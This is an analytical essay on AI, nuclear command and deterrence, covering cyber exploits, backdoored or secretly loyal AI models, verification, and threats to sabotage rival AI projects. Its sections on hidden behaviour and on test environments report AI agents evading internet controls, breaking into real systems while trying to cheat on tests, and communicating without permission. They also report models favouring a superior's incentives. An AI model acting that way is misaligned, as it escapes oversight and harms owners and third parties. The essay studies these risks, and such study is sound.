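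The results fit Gartzke and Lindsay's argument fairly well. As it predicts, exploits made teams bolder. The vulnerable teams knew about their weakness, so their caution is evidence of how governments act when they know their systems may be compromised. Teams told that their systems were secure had no such reason for caution, and were in the same position as a government that has missed an intrusion. But nobody played the neighbour, so the game could not show what happens when two confident governments confront each other.

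The numbers are also small. If the four conditions had similar numbers of teams, about six teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did about three with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit much more powerful than a real one would probably be, so the game is better evidence of how leaders might react to such a capability than of how likely they are to have it.

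They recommend networks with more routes and fewer central hubs. A follow-up paper, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that highly centralised command nodes create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Suppose a hacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking any one route. An order then gets through 10 per cent of the time with a single route and 27 per cent of the time with three independent routes. The extra routes make the attacker's gamble in the earlier example much worse.

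### AI models with hidden behaviour

AI models give suppliers and intruders another way to interfere with a state's systems. *AI Integrity*, a June 2026 report from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, from secret loyalties, which lead a model to serve someone's interests across many situations. According to the report, backdoors were already feasible. Models were not yet capable enough to scheme persistently for an attacker, but the report said they might be soon.

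Researchers have already built simpler versions of secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that proof-of-concept loyalties in open-weight models can evade auditors who see only the models' outputs. The paper also describes a publicly available frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* cites research in which a small number of malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the model's size.

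These results show that a military cannot assume a model is sound just because it passes ordinary tests, but they are not evidence that anybody has compromised a fielded weapon. Deferring to someone's political opinions is also very different from obeying that person in a war.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that a backdoor could make an AI agent refuse to carry out a strike. If a rival planted the backdoor, the rival alone would know that the threat was empty, as with a secret intrusion into NC3. If the refusal were instead an unnoticed accident of training, the adversary would have no reason to lower p, and the threat would deter as well as before until someone discovered the fault.

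The foundation also points out that officials have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but leaders of the executive branch have no such reason to look for one that favours them. A model loyal to a small group might serve that group perfectly in a war and still refuse orders from a lawful successor. An adversary would then have to guess which faction could order an attack or call it off.

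Models may favour a superior even if nobody has tampered with them. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models in 5,757 trials that asked for investment recommendations at a fictional company. The models tended to favour the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to. A military model with the same tendency might give a commander an optimistic estimate because the commander wanted one. Human staff do this too. Investment advice is also weak evidence of how a model would behave in a command post.

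### AI agents that left their test environments

The most serious public cases of AI systems escaping their owners' control come from tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this largely to agents trying to cheat on difficult tests. The agents had also found ways to communicate with each other without permission. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that the agents had taken dangerous actions no human directed.

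Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was partly different. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta has disclosed a similar case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

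For a military, the delay in noticing the break-ins may be more worrying than the break-ins themselves. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic did not find its earliest cases, which dated from April, until late July. A commander could likewise believe that an AI system was under control when it was not.

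The companies had asked these models to break into computers and had removed some of the safeguards used in the public versions. None of the models controlled a weapon. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to how often a model would fail at a different task with different safeguards. The incidents show that frontier agents can exceed their instructions and that their owners may not notice. They can't be used to estimate how often a fielded military system would ignore an order or act without one.

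Because the companies disclosed the incidents, every government can take the resulting doubt into account, and no rival gains a secret advantage. The doubt extends beyond American forces. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, says China's military has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems.

### The feared rogue commander

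Contested control can sometimes strengthen deterrence. Suppose an adversary fears that a general might launch nuclear weapons without permission. The general is then a second centre of decision, as an ally with independent control would be, except that nobody has recognised the general's right to decide. Let a be the chance that the general attacks after defiance, and u the chance that the general attacks an adversary that has complied. If the government's own p and r are 0.30 and 0.02, and the general decides independently, then

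p = 1 − 0.70(1 − a) and r = 1 − 0.98(1 − u).

Here are four cases with L = 100.

| General | a | u | p | r | (p − r)L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 28 |
| Quick to retaliate | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 51 |
| Equally dangerous either way | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 17 |
| More dangerous when the adversary complies | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 7 |

All three disobedient generals raise both p and r, but only the one who is quick to retaliate widens the gap between them. With these figures, a rogue commander strengthens deterrence if u is less than about 71 per cent of a. General Ripper, who orders an unauthorised attack on the Soviet Union in *Dr. Strangelove*, would fail this test, because no Soviet act of defiance prompts the attack.

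Contested control can therefore strengthen deterrence, but tolerating such a general is still usually a bad idea for a government. If B is 10, an obedient general already provides enough deterrence, so the government would be accepting an unnecessary 5 per cent risk of an unauthorised nuclear attack. The general who is quick to retaliate helps only if the stakes are higher, such as at a B of 40, where the threat fails with the obedient general but works with this one. Even then, the adversary may try to kill the general or destroy the weapons first, and the government will find it harder to negotiate because it cannot promise that the general will hold fire.

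A leader might pretend to have a general like this and warn that the army is hard to restrain. But an adversary that suspects the leader is pretending will discount the warning, and one that believes the warning may prepare for war.

An unpredictable AI system could have the same effect on an adversary, provided the adversary believed the system was much more likely to attack after defiance than after compliance. The test incidents don't support that belief. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to try to pass a test, and Hugging Face had done nothing to provoke them.

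## Proving to an adversary who or what decides

A government that has settled who or what controls its weapons still has to get its adversary to believe it. Depending on its aims, it may want to prove any of three claims:

1. A machine will act if the adversary crosses a line. Belief in this raises p.
2. A human will decide whether to use force. Belief in this mostly lowers r, because it eases the fear of a malfunction.
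3. The state can stop its own system. Belief in this also lowers r, because the state could halt an attack that began by mistake.

A state that proves it can stop its launch machine weakens its claim that the machine will act.

To prove that a machine will act, a state has to show that the machine is on and that nobody can override it. Displaying the machine cannot rule out a hidden off switch. To prove that a human will decide, the state has to show that no order can reach the weapons without a human decision. Visitors may see an officer with a key at one console but cannot tell whether another circuit bypasses it. A state can show that it is able to stop a system by starting and halting it in a test, but a peacetime test over working links is weak evidence that the state could stop the system in a war after an enemy had cut those links. The test may also help the enemy learn how to send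 the stop command.

Reassuring a rival also takes stronger proof than threatening one. In the commitment game, a 9 per cent chance that the machine was active was enough to deter, so a threat can work even if the rival doubts that the machine is active. But a rival preparing for the worst may not be reassured by a 91 per cent chance that no such machine exists.

### Why software is hard to inspect

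Arms inspectors have traditionally counted and measured objects such as missiles, which take months to build and can each be in only one place at a time. But an engineer can copy a launch program in seconds, or change the one line that makes it wait for a person's approval.

Suppose inspectors read a launch program and find that it does nothing until an officer approves. They record the program's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if even one character is altered. If they return a month later and get the same hash, they know that the copy in front of them matches the one they read. They still can't tell whether that copy controls the missiles, because another computer may be able to send the same order, or the owner may have run a different program all month and restored the approved one that morning.

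Inspectors could match a learned model's hash and still be unable to tell from its billions of numerical values how it would behave in a crisis. Backdoors are hard to find for the same reason.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The system worked once, under test conditions | Whether it is on now, and would work under attack | Signals and timing that a rival can record |
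| Public commitment | The government's stated policy | Whether practice matches the policy | Very little |
| Private message | What the sender wants the other side to think | Whether the sender is sincere and has the authority | Anything confidential in it, if the recipient leaks it |
| The adversary's own intelligence | What the adversary observed without the owner's help | Whether the owner hid or staged something | The adversary's sources, if it reveals what it knows |
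| Inspection | The state of the equipment on that day | Other sites and later changes | Layout, staff and weak points |
| Attestation by hardware or cryptography | Which program a particular chip loaded | Whether the weapons obey that chip | The program's identity, and a possible way in for hackers |

American intelligence could observe the Soviet test of Perimeter in November 1984, so the evidence did not depend on Soviet claims. But the test did not show how much of the system was automatic.

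A private message can include details that a government would never publish, but the sender risks little by lying because no voters or allies will notice a broken promise. General Milley's call to Beijing was weaker still because he did not control the weapons he was talking about.

How much a piece of evidence should change an adversary's estimate depends on how easily a state with something to hide could also produce it. Suppose an adversary sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival has secretly automated its launches. Every state with real human control would sign a pledge to keep it, and so would 90 per cent of secret automators. A signature therefore lowers the adversary's estimate only from 20 per cent to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.80), or about 18 per cent. An inspection that would catch a hidden system 60 per cent of the time, and finds nothing, lowers it from 20 per cent to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.80),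 or about 9 per cent. If the chance of an unprovoked attack is 0.10 with automation and 0.01 with human control, the adversary's overall estimate of that chance, r, starts at 0.028. The pledge lowers r to about 0.027, and the inspection lowers it to about 0.018.

### Costly signals about AI

A pledge is more credible if breaking it would harm whoever made it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds two types of costly signal to the familiar two, tying hands and sinking costs, and gives examples for AI. The last column of the table below applies each type to military command.

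| Type | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | Problem for military command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies | A secret breach costs nothing |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Large testing facilities | A state building an automated launch system would want to test it too |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | The state can stop paying in a crisis |
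| Reducible costs | At the start, with some of the cost offset later | More interpretable AI models | The interpretable model may not be the one in use |

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) reports experiments in which all four types of cost could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs could do so even when it was low. This is encouraging for measures such as interpretable models. But a signal's credibility depends on more than its cost when the rival cannot see whether the sender is still complying.

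A signal is also more credible when a dishonest state would lose more by sending it than an honest one would. For example, a launch circuit that cannot close until two people turn mechanical keys might cost any state 5 units to install. A state that planned to automate its launches would also lose a capability it values at 50, so it has a much stronger reason to refuse. A new testing centre is weaker evidence of a state's intentions because it costs both kinds of state the same. The keys stop being a good signal if the state can secretly build a second circuit without them, so inspection would then be needed.

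### Inspections that also help an attacker

CSET mentions a tension between openness and security. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tension is the main obstacle to arms control of every kind. In the paper's model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The chance that monitoring catches cheating must be high enough that the first state prefers to comply. Monitoring must also reveal so little else that the second state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

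A simplified version shows how these requirements can clash. Let t be the chance that inspectors catch a hidden launch system. Compared with complying, the inspected state gains 40 if it cheats successfully and loses 60 if it is caught. It therefore complies only if 60t is greater than 40(1 − t), which means t must be above 0.40. But the inspections also help the rival plan an attack. Attacking is worth 100t − 45 to the rival and the deal is worth 5, so the rival keeps the deal only if t is below 0.50. Both states therefore keep the deal if t is between 0.40 and 0.50.

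Now suppose the same inspections reveal more about where the commanders and cables are, so that an attack is worth 150t − 45. The rival would attack once t passed 0.33, but the inspected state would cheat unless t exceeded 0.40. No level of inspection prevents both the attack and the cheating, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections that took place never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which governments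 could monitor by spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

The Iraqi case is less clear-cut than the model because Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics as an obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements largely because neither side will accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other side's hawks.

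Nuclear command software is probably close to the worst case for the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman expect this trade-off to be severe when the thing to be limited is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian technology and hard to inspect without exposing other secrets. Launch software has all of these features, and inspecting it could expose the codes, links and people an attacker would most like to know about. To prove that an officer must approve every launch, a state may have to show where that officer works, and an attacker would then know whom to kill to prevent retaliation.

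Some inspections are still possible. The superpowers held two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles and reached a treaty with inspections only in the second, when they considered the trade-off less severe. An agreement on command systems might likewise start with equipment far from the most sensitive sites.

### Pledges of human control

Governments have so far relied mainly on public commitments, whose wording varies a good deal.

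| Date | Who | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Information and execution |
| November 2024 | United States and China | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Safeguards, including human action to execute an order |
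| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | All of NC3 |
| October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | The decision |

The three Western powers made their promise in a working paper for the UN. Shanahan points out that it does not mention AI, and that similar language was in the original draft of a State Department declaration on military AI but not in the published version. The understanding Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached two years after the working paper covered only the decision itself. Congress used "should" in section 1638, so the section is weaker than a ban. India's delegate also said "should", in a speech quoted in The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

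Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the broadest wording. The Assembly "demands" human control of nuclear command, control and communications, but its resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to inform relevant forums voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security". The resolution does not provide for inspections.

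No nuclear-armed state voted for the text. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that it ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear states run their systems. The votes are therefore poor evidence that any of the nine wants to let a machine decide.

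The United States has also resisted the UN's broader work on military AI. A United Nations record shows that a companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning about "creating a global governance regime". The resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). In October the United States considered the UN the wrong place to debate military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

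Russia's position is the least clear of the major powers'. In resolution 80/23 the Assembly cited pledges by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia. Moscow said it voted against the resolution because the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Russia objected again at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to InDepthNews (2026), it alone opposed language on AI in nuclear command in the early drafts, and the language later disappeared. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure to agree largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran.

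Russia may object to the forum more than to the principle. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, relaying a report in the *South China Morning Post*, described the three countries as seeking an agreement on human control around a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. But a state with something to hide could also insist on a private forum, so Russia's rivals can infer little from its reluctance. In the earlier example, if 60 per cent of secret automators and 40 per cent of states with human control would refuse to sign a pledge, a refusal would raise the adversary's estimate of the chance that a state has secretly automated only from 20 to 27 per cent.

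The 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons made the most recent appeal on 4 December 2026, calling on nuclear states to ensure human control. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports.

### What a pledge about the decision leaves out

A human can keep the final decision and still have little influence over its outcome. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out that by the time a person authorises force, software that gathers intelligence and prioritises targets has already shaped how they see the choice.

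Suppose that during a crisis the warning system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly showing an attack, and that a leader who sees such a warning orders a launch 90 per cent of the time. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.9 in 1,000. Removing the leader would raise it only to 1 in 1,000. A leader who had independent evidence, and so launched on only 10 per cent of false warnings, would cut it to 0.1 in 1,000. An adversary trying to estimate r needs to know which of these leaders it faces, but it can't learn this from a promise that a human will decide, because both could truthfully make that promise.

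This gap already matters. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast amounts of data. This use of AI is compatible with the US–China statement, which does not cover how either side analyses data. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever analysts use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help the president judge the advice, but a foreign government would still have to take Washington's word for it.

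The 2022 Western promise comes closer to covering advice because it applies to actions "critical to informing" a decision. It does not specify which actions are critical or how much human involvement is enough, so having an analyst look briefly at a screen might meet the requirement.

Narrow pledges still have some value because officers and engineers can learn from them what their leaders have ruled out, and diplomats have a text they can make more precise.

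### Technical ways to verify AI systems

Attestation is the most developed technical method. It lets an outsider check which program a computer has loaded:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside a chip.
2. When the computer starts, the chip calculates the hash of the software.
3. The outsider sends a random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the number together.
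5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

Cloud companies already sell a version of this for AI chips, mainly to customers who want to keep their data private. Military verification is harder because the state under inspection owns the machine and can take it apart. In October 2025 American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from up-to-date servers with Intel and AMD processors. A state that did this could report the approved program while running another. Beijing would also have little reason to trust a signature from an American chip in an American command post, since Washington might have obtained the key from the manufacturer.

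Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for a secret key in the hardware. They are mathematical evidence that a computation was carried out correctly, and they can keep the model hidden. In 2024 a system called zkLLM produced such a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for missile warning, though a thousandfold improvement would bring it to about a second. Even an instant proof would show only that a certain model gave a certain output for a certain input. The input could still be a false radar track, and something else could control the weapons.

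Most work on verifying AI agreements is about much larger targets than a launch program. In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined how states could check compliance with rules on AI development and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips. They identified six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. These methods may help states monitor a rival's frontier AI projects, but they would be much less useful for checking a launch program small enough to run on a single old computer.

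Simple hardware may be easier to check than software, because an inspector can examine a mechanical lock without reading any code. Pravda.Ru lists proposals to separate launch systems physically from networks that run AI, to connect them only through one-way links called "data diodes", and to require two people to operate mechanical controls. Inspecting such hardware could provide fairly good evidence that people control the equipment at that site, but the inspector would learn nothing about undeclared sites or about the quality of the information those people receive.

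### Two programs that can read each other

A result in game theory shows what perfect verification could achieve. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or attack. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1. Promises to hold back don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

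Suppose each state hands the choice to a program that can read the other's code before acting. Both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack." The programs match, so both states get 3. If A submits a different program, B's program attacks and A gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by changing its program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. B's program is an ideal deterrent because it always punishes a program that differs and always spares one that matches, so p is 1 and r is 0.

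The version that compares text is fragile, since one extra space in either program would make both states attack. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too, so the two can be written differently.

A more serious problem for real militaries is that the program they show may not be the one they run. If A can show B the agreed program and secretly run one that always attacks, A gets 5 instead of 3. B has the same incentive, so cooperation collapses. Suppose inspectors catch a switch with probability d, and a state they catch gets 1. Switching then yields 5 − 4d on average, which is less than 3 only if the inspectors catch more than half of all switches.

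The game also treats reading the code as harmless. A rival that read real command software might find a flaw that let it disable the other side's weapons, which might make attacking worth much more than 5. Real programs would also depend on sensors, so two identical programs could receive different data, and one could attack because of a false alarm. If people keep the final decision, as the American, Chinese, British and French governments have promised, the most important part of the system has no code for an adversary to read.

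## Threats to sabotage a rival's frontier AI project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that states would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that came close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

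### From spying to air strikes

A state may fear that a rival will keep control of a superintelligence and use it to produce weapons that let the rival dominate everyone else, or that the rival will lose control of it and the system will threaten every country. The first fear assumes that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an essay supporting MAIM, calls overcoming it "a high bar".

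The proposed response is a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies follow the rival's chips, data centres and researchers.
2. Covert operations spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or their power supply.
5. Attacks spread to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from an institute that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, explains that an escalation ladder gives the target chances to back down. The ladder also lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

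Several other measures are meant to keep this arrangement stable. States would tell each other which projects they could not accept. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a race. Inspections and other verification would gradually supplement spying. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the team that proposed MAIM, predicted that mutual sabotage would become the default as governments recognised the danger.

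### Sabotage compared with nuclear retaliation

A leader would have a practical reason to carry out a threat of sabotage because it could still prevent the feared harm, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after the damage is done. But the leader might be unwilling to start a conflict with a nuclear power on uncertain evidence, or might act too late.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list features that made MAD effective but that MAIM lacks or may lack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is clear, and the victim can almost certainly do terrible damage in return with its surviving weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that these are the wrong tests because MAIM relies on preemption, and a sabotaged training run sets a project back whether or not anyone knows who sabotaged it.

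That is true of the damage, but they also argue that small early attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. For the warning to work, the rival has to know that it was attacked, and preferably by whom and why. Engineers who find a ruined training run may blame a bug.

The condition (p − r)L > B doesn't fit this case well, because successful sabotage also removes the gain from defiance. Suppose ordinary AI is worth 30 to a state and dominance would be worth another 100. If the state expects racing to bring sabotage that destroys all of this value with probability s, racing is worth 130(1 − s). If it still expects sabotage with probability r after stopping at ordinary AI, stopping is worth 30(1 − r).

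| Case | s | r | Value of racing | Value of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sabotage, good assurance | 0.80 | 0 | 26 | 30 | Deters |
| Reliable sabotage, poor assurance | 0.80 | 0.20 | 26 | 24 | Fails |
| Less reliable sabotage | 0.60 | 0 | 52 | 30 | Fails |
| Stopping means giving up all advanced AI | 0.80 | 0 | 26 | 0 | Fails |

The last row reflects an objection from RAND. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state which halts its AI development loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply to especially risky methods, so that a state still has something to lose if it complies. On these figures, their reply works only if the state believes sabotage has at least a 77 per cent chance of succeeding. Fear of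 a wider war would lower that threshold, but it could also stop the saboteur from acting.

### What sabotage has to achieve

For MAIM to work, four things must be true:

1. States can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.
2. They agree roughly on where the red line is.
3. They can disrupt a project in time.
4. They can survive the response.

Jason Ross Arnold disputes the first in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can detect data centres but not better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model built with far less computing power than its American rivals used. A government could also mistake a large purchase of chips for a race to superintelligence when the buyer only wanted to offer cloud services.

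Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 80 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. About 70 per cent of the projects they flag will be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say this would be true in any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's transparency measures would help. MIRI had already pointed out that this is circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The threat also gives the other side a reason to hide its progress. Arnold expects states to spread disinformation that makes their projects look less advanced than they are.

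The suggested red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI objects that by then it may be too late to respond. Companies also automate their research gradually, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections. They add that a vague line can still deter, as American warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seem to have done. But a recursion could be harder to detect than an attack that cuts off power, because a foreign government might learn of it only from a spy.

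They also say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If so, a rival would be asking companies to abandon a course they are already on, which is closer to compellence than to deterrence. MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That line would be easier to monitor, but it would also forbid a larger share of useful AI, so a state that complied would have less to lose.

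On the third premise, MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's author had taken part in or seen tabletop exercises in which the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, but the sabotage never stopped AI development.

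Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are more fragile than this. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, the projects' security is poor, and a powerful state could block their chip supplies for months or years. Sabotage may also only need to delay a project. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, the rival catches up, provided its own project is unharmed. The leader then has the same reason to attack the rival's project.

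*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models this rivalry as a game between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Neither state gains anything by holding back, because its rival will attack anyway. In the terms used so far, r is as high as p, so the sabotage no longer deters anything. Repeating the game, adding decisive new weapons, or allowing a preemptive strike made the rivalry less stable. Shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could make cooperation possible, though all of these results depend on the payoffs the model assumes.

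The last premise is that the saboteur can tolerate the victim's retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that being dominated later is a smaller risk than a nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes will change as governments understand the stakes, and that a bid for dominance could itself count as an act of war. But the victim decides how to respond, and it may not accept that its own project was the first act of war.

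In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tries to quantify a similar argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China would then carry out sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Delaney multiplies these to get about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. However, he counts sabotage only if the attacks themselves cause a six-month delay. The first two steps therefore already give a 42 per cent chance of such a delay, and 25 per cent is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply that damaging attacks without a settlement are a serious possibility.

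### How Beijing heard an American proposal

The idea of attacking a rival's AI has since entered mainstream policy debate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) considers a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. It recommends that American officials rehearse deciding when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops AGI first. Theft could narrow a dangerous gap without destroying anything, but a state that discovers an intruder in its network may not be able to tell theft from sabotage.

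TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's author, Jacob Stokes, as calling missiles and bombs the final and "most dangerous" option, though the headline made this sound like a recommendation. In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper stressed that Stokes had worked in the White House and suggested that such ideas might become official policy.

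A state newspaper has its own reasons to sound outraged, so its editorial does not show what Chinese leaders believe. But the episode illustrates a problem with MAIM's plan to communicate red lines. The think tank's list of options named no line that China could avoid crossing, so it could raise Beijing's estimate of r without serving as a useful threat.

### When a company owns the target

A threat works best when the party it would hurt can also meet the demand. That is often not true of a private AI project, as Iran showed in 2026 during its war with the United States.

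On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks knocked the facilities offline and disrupted banking and payments. Later that month, Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that it would treat 18 American companies as "legitimate targets". Asia Society's *Iran is hitting data centers* says the Guard suspected the companies of supporting American intelligence, communications and AI.

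In April the Guard threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI was developing with several partners. The Next Web (2026) describes a video that showed the campus in night-vision footage. Iran said it would attack the campus if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). OpenAI and its partners would have suffered the loss, although only Washington controlled whether the condition was met.

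Iran was trying to protect its power plants, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so this was not a test of MAIM. One part of MAIM is still more believable now that a state has bombed commercial data centres. Those centres belonged to an American company, but they were in smaller countries already within range, and the bombing happened during a war. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be a much graver step.

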